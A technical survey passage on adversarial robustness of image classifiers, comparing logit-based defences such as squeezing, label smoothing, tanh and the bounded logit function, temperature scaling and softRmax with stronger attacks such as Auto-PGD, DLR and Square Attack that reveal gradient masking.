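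A weak attack can reverse a comparison between defences, as it did on CIFAR-10. At ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget, squeezing had 27.0% accuracy under the default ten-step attack and adversarial training had 16.0%. With 400 steps, each twice as large, and 100 restarts, squeezing fell to 1.7% and adversarial training to 6.7%.

Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 classes. Each attack in the table targeted a random wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Even so, the strongest attack reduced the accuracy of the squeezed and clean-paired networks to 0.8% and 0.7%, hardly better than the 0.4% of a network with standard training. When the target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, accuracy fell to 0.0% for both the squeezed and clean-paired networks.

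SPSA did not show the full drop in accuracy. The squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, against 5.0% under the best PGD attack. This is probably because SPSA estimates the slopes of the same uneven surface, so it can get stuck on the same peaks. The exception was clean pairing on CIFAR-10, where SPSA reduced accuracy to 0.3%. Each SPSA test also used only one starting point, so restarts might have made the attack stronger.

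Mosbach and colleagues concluded that squeezing and clean pairing make adversarial examples harder to find without providing robustness. Their evidence is strong for their own networks, but they did not test the later networks of Shafahi and colleagues, which used a different penalty and, in some cases, much longer training. However, the best squeezed MNIST network of Shafahi and colleagues reached 79% accuracy under essentially the same default attack that gave 70.6% in Mosbach and colleagues' tests, so that result is little evidence of how it would fare against larger steps and thousands of restarts.

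### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

The smoothed CIFAR-10 network of Fu and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 74.8% to 0.15%, shows a similar pattern. They chose the smoothing strength that gave the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. The table compares this network with their two adversarially trained networks under eight attacks at 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
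|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 1.6/255 | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps of 0.8/255 | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.4/255 | 73.15% | 51.14% | 55.89% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Output Diversified Initialization, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

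MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class at each restart. Output Diversified Initialization starts from points where the network's logits differ widely, instead of from random points. Both use the margin loss and the same small steps as 20-step PGD.

The Auto-PGD result is the most informative because the attack reduced accuracy to 6.86% even though it used plain cross-entropy, whose gradient contained the same average over wrong classes. Its main advantage was its initial step of 16/255, twenty times the step size of 20-step PGD. It also took 100 steps and carried over part of each previous move. For this network, the averaged gradient was therefore a smaller obstacle than the local peaks, which large steps can jump over. Fu and colleagues likewise found that changing the starting points helped the attacker most, followed by taking larger steps and then changing the loss.

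They illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional example. Smoothing compresses the range of the logits and moves the points where two logits cross further apart, so fewer crossings lie within the budget. An attack that follows the true class's logit downward can then reach the edge of the budget without finding a crossing. If there were no crossing within the budget in either direction, the model would have some real robustness, but the drop in accuracy to 0.15% shows that almost every image still had an adversarial example.

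FGSM fooled the smoothed network more often than 20-step PGD did, which also happened in one of Shafahi and colleagues' tests. PGD was the stronger attack on the other two networks.

Gradient masking could also explain some or all of the gains in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, because all four attacks it tests use the network's own gradients. The attacks are FGSM, BIM (a version of PGD), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

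### A loss that ignores shift and scale

The margin loss avoids the averaged gradient but still depends on the scale of the logits, and an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. The attacker tries to maximise the loss.

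To see why scale and shift do not matter, replace every logit z with az + b, where a is positive. The constant b cancels in both differences. The numerator and the denominator are then each multiplied by a, which cancels in the ratio. The cat example shows the result:

| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
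| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.00 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | 0 to machine precision | −200 | −0.5 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The classifiers in the first four rows make identical decisions and have the same DLR. The last row is the earlier adversarial example, where "dog" scores higher than "cat".

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving nothing to maximise. It also favours images on which the top two classes are close together and well ahead of the rest. For attacks aimed at a chosen class t, Croce and Hein use

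targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits prevents the ratio from becoming constant when t is the third-ranked class. The formula requires at least four classes.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 defended networks without random components. The figures are average robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows results for the version of PGD that was most often the strongest of the six tested.

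| Loss | PGD, fixed step size | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Across these defences, replacing cross-entropy mattered more than adapting the step size, whereas the opposite was true for the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues. An attack that makes only one of these changes will overestimate the robustness of some defences. DLR was also more dependable than the margin loss, which was up to 21 points worse on individual networks and never more than 5 points better across all the attack versions.

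AutoAttack combines several remedies so that testers need not guess which one a defence requires:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy runs for 100 iterations, keeping its large initial step for at least the first 22.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR runs for 100 iterations against each of nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 this covers every possible error, so the attack does not depend on which wrong class is leading at the start.
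- A targeted version of FAB also tries nine classes.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients at all.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as a final verdict. The DLR loss is invariant when all the logits are shifted or rescaled equally, but not when a curved function compresses some logits more than others.

### A logit penalty in 2026

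Recent work still reports large gains from methods that include a logit penalty. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of the uncertainty relation in quantum physics to derive a trade-off between sharp class boundaries and low sensitivity to the pixels. To test its predictions, they fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial examples.

Their basic method, input masking, applies to training images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. It finds the pixels with the largest product of normalised pixel value and normalised loss gradient, and replaces them with random values. The extended method also penalises the variance of each image's logits and adds a consistency term, which pulls the prediction for a masked image towards the prediction for a blank image of the same average brightness.

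The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Each attack used 20 steps.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| Masking only | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| Masking, penalty and consistency | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |

With masking alone, the network seemed far more robust than TRADES until the attack used the DLR loss, which reduced its accuracy to 1.28%. Adding the penalty and the consistency term raised its accuracy under DLR to 43.29%, slightly above TRADES. The network also had much higher clean accuracy than TRADES and took less than a third of the time to fine-tune. But its accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy fell by 40 points to 36.92%, below TRADES.

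Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as specific to the attack's loss and do not claim a result under the full AutoAttack. Even 36.92% may be too high, because the two attacks may succeed on different images. Counting an image as lost when either attack succeeds could give a much lower figure. Results under PGD and Auto-PGD also differ by 26 points, although both attacks used cross-entropy and 20 steps. For TRADES, the difference is 0.2 points. This strong dependence on the step-size rule suggests that some masking remains.

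The paper states that the trained network has no mechanism for obscuring gradients, since it receives every test image unaltered. This rules out masking by a processing step at test time, but the network could still have acquired an uneven loss surface in training, as the squeezed networks did.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the logit penalty, because Zhang and colleagues always combined it with the consistency term. For the ResNet-18, the penalty's weight was only 0.00005. By the same calculation as for squeezing, a penalty this weak has its optimum at a gap of about 11, compared with about 3 for squeezing with λ = 0.1. The consistency term had a weight of 0.8 and may well have constrained the logits more than the penalty did. It pulls predictions towards those for a blank image, which contains almost no information about its class, so it discourages confidence much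 as label smoothing does.

The results also varied with the architecture. On an EfficientNet-B0, the extended method raised accuracy under DLR from 0.20% to 28.36%, about the same as TRADES. Under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, its accuracy was 21.89%, compared with 30.48% for TRADES. On a small vision transformer, it raised accuracy under DLR only from 13.96% to 15.91%, less than half the accuracy of TRADES.

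### Random scaling as a deliberate mask

Another recent defence, *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number m at every query to mislead black-box attackers who rely on class scores. This leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

Square Attack, for instance, keeps a change to the image only if the true class's lead shrinks. In the cat example, the lead in probability is 0.42 with the original logits, 0.20 if m is 0.5, and almost 1 if m is 10. An attacker who compares two queries may therefore discard a change that helps the attack or keep one that hinders it.

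The tests used a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The defence reduced its success rate to 59.85% with m between 0.5 and 10, and to 43.05% with m between 0.5 and 1,000. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the wider range reduced the success rate from 100% to 48.52%.

The attack success rate grows slowly with more queries, which Dashtbani and colleagues interpret as a sign of genuine robustness. But the defence never changes the predicted class, so every adversarial example for the original network still works. An attacker with access to the network can ignore the random factor, and one who uses only the predicted class is unaffected by it, as the paper acknowledges.

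Attackers who use the scores can average them over repeated queries. With m between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack succeeded on about 40% of images with a single query per step, 55% when it averaged ten queries and 74% when it averaged 100. Averaging requires proportionally more queries, which Dashtbani and colleagues argue also makes attacks easier to detect.

An attacker should be able to get around the scaling with fewer queries than averaging needs. In the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues, the attacker receives the scaled logits, and DLR cancels any common factor. For example, the loss is −0.5 whether the logits are 2, 1 and 0 or 6, 3 and 0. Square Attack with DLR as its objective would therefore get the same information from each query as it would from the undefended network. If the service returned probabilities instead, the attacker could use their logarithms, which differ from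 the scaled logits only by a shared constant that DLR also cancels. The attacker could repeat any query in which a large m had rounded a probability to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but not an attack of this kind.

Tailoring an attack to a defence can make it much more successful, as Dashtbani and colleagues also found when they attacked AAA. This defence, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the logits so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images. Dashtbani and colleagues modified it to reverse direction after ten attempts in a row without progress, so that it could escape the misleading local minima. The modified attack succeeded on 81.42% of images, with an average of about 2,900 queries per successful attack.

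## Tanh and other bounded functions before softmax

A designer can also keep the logits small by building a limit into the network. The last layer still computes one number uₖ for each class, which Kanai and colleagues call the *pre-logit*. A bounded function g and a fixed scale factor γ then turn it into the logit:

zₖ = γ · g(uₖ)

Softmax and the cross-entropy loss are unchanged. The usual choices for g are tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−u)), a similar S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

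### The cap on confidence

With tanh, the true logit is at most γ and the wrong logits are at least −γ, so no gap can exceed 2γ. For K classes, the probability of the true class is therefore at most

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−2γ))

With the sigmoid, the largest gap is γ, so γ replaces 2γ in the formula.

| γ | Tanh, 10 classes | Sigmoid, 10 classes | Tanh, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
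| 1 | 0.451 | 0.232 | 0.069 |
| 1.2 | 0.551 | 0.269 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.691 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.943 | 0.996 |

A low cap does not necessarily reduce accuracy, because the model still predicts the class with the highest logit. However, the cap sets a minimum loss, about 0.80 for tanh with γ = 1 and ten classes.

The largest gap in that case, 2, is also the best gap under label smoothing with α = 0.55. Label smoothing raises the loss when the gap exceeds its best value, but with tanh, a larger pre-logit for the true class always lowers the loss a little further.

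### Before or after training

Tanh is an increasing function, so adding it to a trained network changes none of the network's decisions, and an attacker can ignore it. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) makes the same point about softmax, arguing that the layer before it already determines the answer, so an attack can use that layer's output.

Training through tanh changes the gradients and therefore the weights that the network learns. But the trained network still picks the class with the highest pre-logit, so any real robustness must come from how the pre-logits respond to the pixels.

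### Bounded logits, unbounded pre-logits

Theorem 2 of Kanai and colleagues concerns what training does to the pre-logits. With tanh or the sigmoid before softmax, the optimal logits are finite but every optimal pre-logit is infinite. The proof for tanh has four steps:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the pre-logit uₖ is γ · (pₖ − tₖ) · (1 − tanh² uₖ), where pₖ is the probability of class k and tₖ is its one-hot target.
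2. At a minimum, this slope is zero for every class.
3. The factor pₖ − tₖ cannot be zero. Finite logits give every class a probability strictly between 0 and 1, while the target is exactly 0 or 1.
4. The factor 1 − tanh² uₖ must therefore be zero, which happens only when uₖ is infinite.

The theorem makes the same assumptions as the earlier one about plain cross-entropy, which guaranteed only one infinite logit.

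The table shows the loss for ten classes and γ = 1 when the true class has pre-logit u and the other nine classes each have pre-logit −u.

| u | Size of each logit | Slope of tanh | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 | 1.0859 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.8368 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 | 0.8021 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 | 0.7967 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 | 0.7966 |

The gains soon become tiny, so pre-logits grow slowly. In the simplified problem where training moves one image's outputs directly, the pre-logit gap eventually grows like the logarithm of the training time. The logit gap under plain cross-entropy grows at the same rate, so tanh moves the growth one step back in the network rather than removing it. In real training, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counteracts this growth.

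A network with infinite pre-logits isn't necessarily fragile, because the gaps between the pre-logits are infinite too. The same holds for infinite logits. Kanai and colleagues conclude only that bounded logits might not be enough.

The theorem shows why the logits of such a network are a poor guide to its robustness. Tanh distorts the gap-to-gradient ratio far more when the pre-logits are larger than in the earlier example. If two pre-logits are 5 and −5 and an attacker can move each towards the other at a rate of 500 per unit of pixel change, they become equal at a distance of 0.01. After tanh with γ = 1, the ratio gives an estimated distance of 11, which is eleven times the pixel range.

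### Testing norms against robustness

Kanai and colleagues tested whether small logits are enough by training ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. They used eight settings each of label smoothing (α from 0.005 to 0.85), logit squeezing (λ from 0.005 to 0.9) and tanh (γ from 0.1 to 1.2).

The researchers trained each network for 350 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and kept the version with the highest clean accuracy. They attacked the test images with 100 iterations of PGD, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget. For each network, they plotted robust accuracy against the average L2 and L-infinity norms of the logits on clean images. For the tanh networks, they also plotted it against the norms of the pre-logits.

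For smoothing and squeezing, robust accuracy was close to zero when the logit norm was above about seven. The value seven may matter little in itself, because the networks above it were probably those with almost no regularisation. The formula for the best gap implies that the weakest smoothing in the experiment has optimal logits with an L2 norm of about 7.1 and an L-infinity norm of about 6.7, if their average is zero.

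The tanh networks are a more decisive test of whether small logits are sufficient for robustness. Each network's ten logits were at most 1.2 in absolute value, so their L2 norm could not exceed 3.8, and all eight networks were far below the threshold. Those with large pre-logits were still vulnerable, so small logits are not sufficient.

Multiplying the logits by a small γ may not help either, because a network trained with, say, γ = 0.1 can cancel the factor by making its last-layer weights ten times larger.

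The evidence against tanh is stronger than the evidence for smoothing and squeezing, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the experiment used a single kind of PGD with a fixed step size. In a separate test by Kanai and colleagues at 8/255, a targeted Auto-PGD attack with five restarts reduced the accuracy of squeezed and smoothed ResNet-18 networks trained on clean images to 0.0%.

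The tanh result rules out the simplest version of the small-logit hypothesis, that a network is robust because the numbers entering softmax are small. Whether a tanh network has small logits depends partly on how we define logits. If we count tanh as part of the loss, the pre-logits become the logits, and these are large.

Kanai and colleagues responded by looking for a function that keeps both the logits and the pre-logits small. But small pre-logits cannot guarantee robustness either, because rescaling the last layer shrinks them without changing any decision. At most, the size of the logits or pre-logits can indicate how training has changed the network's response to the pixels.

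### Tanh with a high training temperature

Two years later, a similar design seemed to work extremely well. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) also placed tanh or the sigmoid before softmax, with γ = 1. They divided the pre-logits by a temperature T during training (20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10) and removed the temperature for prediction.

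The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded, so lower figures are better for the defender. The first three attacks had a budget of 6/255, and the other two had a roughly corresponding L2 budget. BIM is a version of PGD, run here with 20 steps.

| Attack | Standard network | Defensive distillation | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.58% | 13.85% | 4.04% | 1.7% |
| BIM | 96.75% | 15.11% | 3.07% | 1.14% |
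| Targeted BIM | 68.16% | 73.07% | 0.6% | 0.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 3.08% | 1.75% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 100% | 2.17% | 0.89% |

The cost in clean accuracy was modest, from 83.95% for the standard network to 82.37% with the sigmoid and 80.15% with tanh.

The temperature explains these results better than the bound does. With a temperature of 50, a pre-logit of 100 enters tanh as 2 during training, but as 100 once the temperature is removed. The slope of tanh at 100 is so close to zero that a computer rounds it to exactly zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Tuna and colleagues call this gradient masking and consider it an advantage over defensive distillation, which masks gradients only for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack on a distilled network still has a strong gradient, because the target class has a probability near 0 and the attacker wants it to be 1.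 The flat region of tanh blocks that gradient too. It also blocks the Carlini–Wagner attack, which avoids softmax but uses the logits, because the logits come after tanh.

The figures suggest gradient masking. Single-step FGSM fooled the tanh network more often than 20-step BIM did. Doubling the maximum perturbation from 3/255 to 6/255 raised BIM's success rate only from 0.95% to 1.14%. Kanai and colleagues' networks used the same function without the temperature, and PGD could fool them.

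An attacker could bypass tanh by attacking the pre-logits directly, or could restore the softmax temperature. Carlini and Wagner used the second approach against defensive distillation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), dividing the logits by the temperature T to stop the gradients from vanishing. Tuna and colleagues did not test either approach or any gradient-free attack.

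### Temperature without a bounded function

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, use only the temperature, without a bounded function. They train with softmax(z/τ), then set τ back to 1 for predictions and attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raising τ from 1 to 50 in training increased a ResNet-50's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 93.04%. The best model in Bunzel's collection reached 75.28%, although Xuan and colleagues trained only on clean images.

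The full set of attacks appears in an earlier thesis by one of the three, Yang (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*:

| Training temperature | Clean | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 0% | 19.19% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 0.02% | 39.79% | 0.54% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 81.54% | 43.35% | 0.83% |
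| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 83.26% | 36.13% | 0.63% |
| 150 | 95.05% | 94.52% | 84.96% | 37.32% | 6.17% |

Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.63% at τ = 50. Almost every image therefore had an adversarial example that PGD missed. The 2025 paper reports only the PGD and Carlini–Wagner results.

Attacking at τ = 1 probably weakens the gradients, although Xuan and colleagues argue that it leaves them at full strength. If training produces a gap of 5 between the logits after they are divided by τ, the logits themselves are 50 apart at τ = 10 and 150 apart at τ = 30. In 32-bit arithmetic the whole gradient rounds to zero above a gap of about 104, which would explain why accuracy under PGD jumps from under 1% to 91% between these two temperatures. It would also explain why accuracy under PGD is almost the same as clean accuracy, since an attack without a gradient leaves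 the image at its starting point. If this explanation is right, these networks have very large logits, and their apparent robustness is not evidence for the small-logit hypothesis.

Xuan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that high temperatures place an image's features at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, leaving PGD with the averaged gradient described earlier. Both effects could be present, and attacking with the logits divided by τ would help separate them.

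They acknowledge that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks. They also classify the DLR loss and FAB as targeted in effect, because both aim for a particular wrong class. That description may be fair, but an attacker can still use both. The more credible benefit is clean accuracy, which rose on CIFAR-100 from 74.58% at τ = 1 to 78.27% at τ = 30.

### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, fixes the norm exactly. During training, it divides each image's vector of pre-logits u by its own L2 norm and by a temperature τ:

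z = u / (τ · ‖u‖₂)

Every image's logits then have an L2 norm of 1/τ. With ten classes, the true class's logit can exceed all the others by at most 1.05/τ, so confidence is at most 0.24 when τ = 1 and 0.9998 when τ = 0.1.

Unlike tanh, this function doesn't push the pre-logits to grow during training, because multiplying them all by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't keep them small. A network can have a logit norm of exactly 1/τ on every image and still change its prediction when the pixels change slightly.

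LogitNorm is designed for out-of-distribution detection, recognising inputs that belong to none of the training classes. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, measured this on ImageNet with a score that is 100% for perfect detection and 50% for guessing. LogitNorm raised the score from 85.23% to 91.54% for images very unlike the training data, but lowered it from 76.02% to 74.62% for more similar images. They also found that LogitNorm squeezes the network's internal features into a few directions and pulls them towards zero, which reduces classification accuracy.

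Their own version divides by the average distance from an image's features to the boundaries between its predicted class and the others. It scored 93.19% and 76.88% in the same two tests. But this distance is measured in feature space, and a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. The detection scores are not evidence of adversarial robustness either, because nobody chose the unfamiliar images to cause an error.

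### Replacing softmax with softRmax

Ziqi Wang and Marco Loog introduced softRmax in 2022 as a replacement for softmax. It turns logits into probabilities by measuring how close the logit vector z is to an ideal vector for each class:

pₖ = (1/‖z − eₖ‖²) / Σⱼ (1/‖z − eⱼ‖²)

The vector eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The class with the highest logit still gets the highest probability, but large logits no longer mean high confidence. For the cat example's logits of 2, 1 and 0, softRmax gives the cat a probability of 0.545. For 20, 10 and 0 it gives only 0.347, close to the 1/3 of a random guess, whereas softmax gives more than 0.999. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the logit vector equals eₖ for the true class k, so the optimal logits are finite without any bounded function or penalty.

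In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, Ingendaa (2024) repeated the original experiments and added others. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ingendaa standardised the pixel values before training, so the perturbation budgets may not be comparable with those elsewhere.

| Attack | Budget as printed | Softmax | SoftRmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.1 | 6.32% | 50.97% |
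| BIM, 50 steps | 0.1 | 0.57% | 26.28% |
| Targeted FGSM, white-box | 0.3 | 12.30% | 50.57% |
| Targeted FGSM, built on another network | 0.3 | 44.09% | 41.18% |
| Average-sample attack | 0.3 | 82.03% | 82.15% |

The average-sample attack moves each pixel in the direction from the average image of the true class to the average image of another class, without using a model.

SoftRmax helped considerably against the white-box attacks but not at all against the other two, although Wang and Loog had reported gains against both kinds. On MNIST, under BIM at a budget of 0.3, Ingendaa's softRmax network had 12.21% accuracy, compared with 43.77% for the softmax network. Wang and Loog had reported 33.94% for softRmax and 0.02% for softmax.

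Ingendaa doubts that gradient masking explains the gains, partly because softRmax kept a clear lead under 50-step BIM. But the longer attack also halved softRmax's accuracy, and gains that appear only in white-box tests are a common sign of masking.

Two attacks that search for the smallest successful change strengthen this suspicion. DeepFool follows the gradients of the logits and so bypasses softRmax, while the Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class. On MNIST, Ingendaa measured the average size of the changes relative to the image, in the L2 norm. DeepFool needed changes of 0.193 for the softRmax network and 0.153 for the softmax one, which suggests that softRmax is more robust. The Boundary Attack, tested on 500 images, found smaller changes for both networks and reversed their order, with 0.104 for softRmax and 0.132 for softmax. Ingendaa could not complete the Boundary Attack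 on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool had given softRmax a fivefold advantage.

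## The bounded logit function

Tanh lets pre-logits grow without limit because it never stops rising. Kanai and colleagues therefore designed a bounded function that peaks at a finite input and then turns back, so that beyond the peak a larger pre-logit no longer lowers the loss. They called it the bounded logit function (BLF). It appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2021. With σ for the sigmoid, the function is

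g(z) = 2{zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ²(z)} − 1

Here z is any input. The logit of class k is γ · g(uₖ), where uₖ is its pre-logit and γ is a fixed scale factor. The expression in braces is the derivative of the swish activation function, zσ(z).

### Where the function turns

The turning points are easier to find after rewriting g in terms of tanh:

1. Since 2σ(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2) and σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = (1 − tanh²(z/2))/4, the function equals tanh(z/2) + (z/2)(1 − tanh²(z/2)).
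2. Its slope is g′(z) = ½ (1 − tanh²(z/2)) (2 − z · tanh(z/2)).
3. The factor 1 − tanh²(z/2) is positive for every finite z, so the slope is zero only where z · tanh(z/2) = 2. The solutions are z ≈ 2.40 and z ≈ −2.40.
4. At these points tanh(z/2) = 2/z. Substituting this into the formula from step 1 gives g(z) = z/2, so the highest and lowest values are about 1.20 and −1.20.

Kanai and colleagues prove looser bounds, with the upper turning point between 2 and 3.24 and the peak between 1 and 1.62. The curve for negative inputs is the same with the signs reversed.

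| z | tanh(z) | BLF | Slope of BLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.855 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.182 | 0.100 |
| 2.4 | 0.984 | 1.200 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.176 | −0.065 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 1.053 | −0.039 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 1.001 | −0.0007 |

BLF and tanh have the same slope at zero and the same limits of 1 and −1. Kanai and colleagues wanted this similarity so that comparing the two functions would mostly test the effect of BLF's finite turning points.

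### Finite logits and finite pre-logits

In Theorem 3, Kanai and colleagues state that with BLF before softmax, the optimal logits and pre-logits are finite. They make the same assumptions as in their theorem about tanh, including that the network can choose the pre-logits of each training image freely. The cross-entropy loss falls whenever the true logit rises or a wrong logit falls, so it is lowest when the true logit is at the maximum of g and every wrong logit is at the minimum. This happens when the true pre-logit is 2.40 and every wrong pre-logit is −2.40, whatever the value of γ.

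The experimental results are consistent with this. When Kanai and colleagues varied γ to compare norms with robustness, the average L-infinity norm of the pre-logits stayed at about 2.4. In the same test, the BLF networks had higher accuracy under PGD at 4/255 than the networks trained with logit squeezing.

The largest possible logit gap is 2.40γ, which caps the confidence for K classes at

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−2.40γ))

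With γ = 1 and ten classes, the cap is 0.55, the same as for tanh with γ = 1.2. Label smoothing with α = 0.45 would also have its optimum at 0.55.

Enlarging the last layer's weights doesn't get around the cap. Doubling the optimal pre-logits to 4.8 and −4.8 would shrink each logit's magnitude from 1.20 to 1.06 and raise the loss from 0.60 to 0.73. With plain scaling or tanh, larger weights would lower the loss.

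Like the earlier theorems, though, this one is limited to the pre-logits of the training images. For a photograph of a cat, the "cat" pre-logit should be 2.40 and the "dog" pre-logit −2.40, and for a photograph of a dog the values should be reversed. The theorem does not constrain how abruptly the values swap between the two photographs.

BLF makes the slopes easier to interpret. If every training image has a pre-logit gap of 4.8, each image's distance to an error depends only on how fast changes to its pixels can close that gap. To withstand a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network needs a pre-logit gradient gap below about 4.8/0.0314, or 153, on average along the attacker's path. Finite optima make such a network possible, but the training loss does not require the gradient gap to be that small.

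### Why γ has to stay fixed

Kanai and colleagues also tried learning γ along with the network's weights. They set γ = log(1 + exp(γ̃)) and trained γ̃, which keeps γ positive. The table gives the best outcome for a ten-class network at different values of γ.

| γ | Largest gap | Confidence cap | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.124 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.550 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 0.931 | 0.072 |
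| 3 | 7.20 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 12.00 | 0.9999 | 0.00006 |

The loss keeps falling as γ grows, so training pushes γ towards infinity. The logits then grow without limit, as they do under ordinary cross-entropy, even if the pre-logits stay at 2.40 and −2.40. In the experiments, BLF with a learnable γ was no more robust than a network without BLF.

This result mildly supports the small-logit hypothesis, since both versions have finite optimal pre-logits and only the one with small logits did better under PGD. One would also expect this result if small logits merely hinder PGD.

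### Past the turning point

Above 2.40, a larger pre-logit gives a smaller logit. A class with a pre-logit of 5 has a logit of 1.05γ and ranks below a class with a pre-logit of 2.4, whose logit is 1.20γ. Unlike tanh, BLF can therefore change the network's decisions, so the argument that an increasing function preserves every adversarial example doesn't strictly apply to it.

The reversal can also push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the true class of an image has a pre-logit of −4, so its logit is a little below −γ. A small step that raises the logit makes the pre-logit more negative, so the logit approaches −γ while the pre-logit moves further from the peak. Pre-logits that start near zero lie between the two turning points, where the logit rises with the pre-logit, which is presumably why networks with BLF train normally.

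An attack that follows gradients can fail in a similar way. For example, if an image has a pre-logit of 3 for the true class and −3 for a wrong class, the logit gap is 2.35 when γ = 1. Following the gradient to narrow this gap raises the true pre-logit and lowers the wrong one, because both logits then move towards their limits of 1 and −1. The gap shrinks to 2 at best, so the logits never become equal. The attacker should instead push the pre-logits towards each other, even though this widens the gap at first.

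Even without this reversal, BLF weakens gradients near its peak. If a pre-logit of 2.4 moves by 0.5 in either direction, BLF's value changes by no more than 0.03. At the theoretical optimum, BLF's slope is zero for every class, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is also zero at each training image, whether the attacker uses cross-entropy or the margin loss.

### Sine and the single wave

Kanai and colleagues also evaluated two other functions that turn back after reaching a peak, a sine and a "single wave". The sine first peaks at π/2, or about 1.57, with a value of 1. It therefore allows the same largest gap as tanh, 2γ, and the same confidence cap of 0.45 for ten classes and γ = 1.

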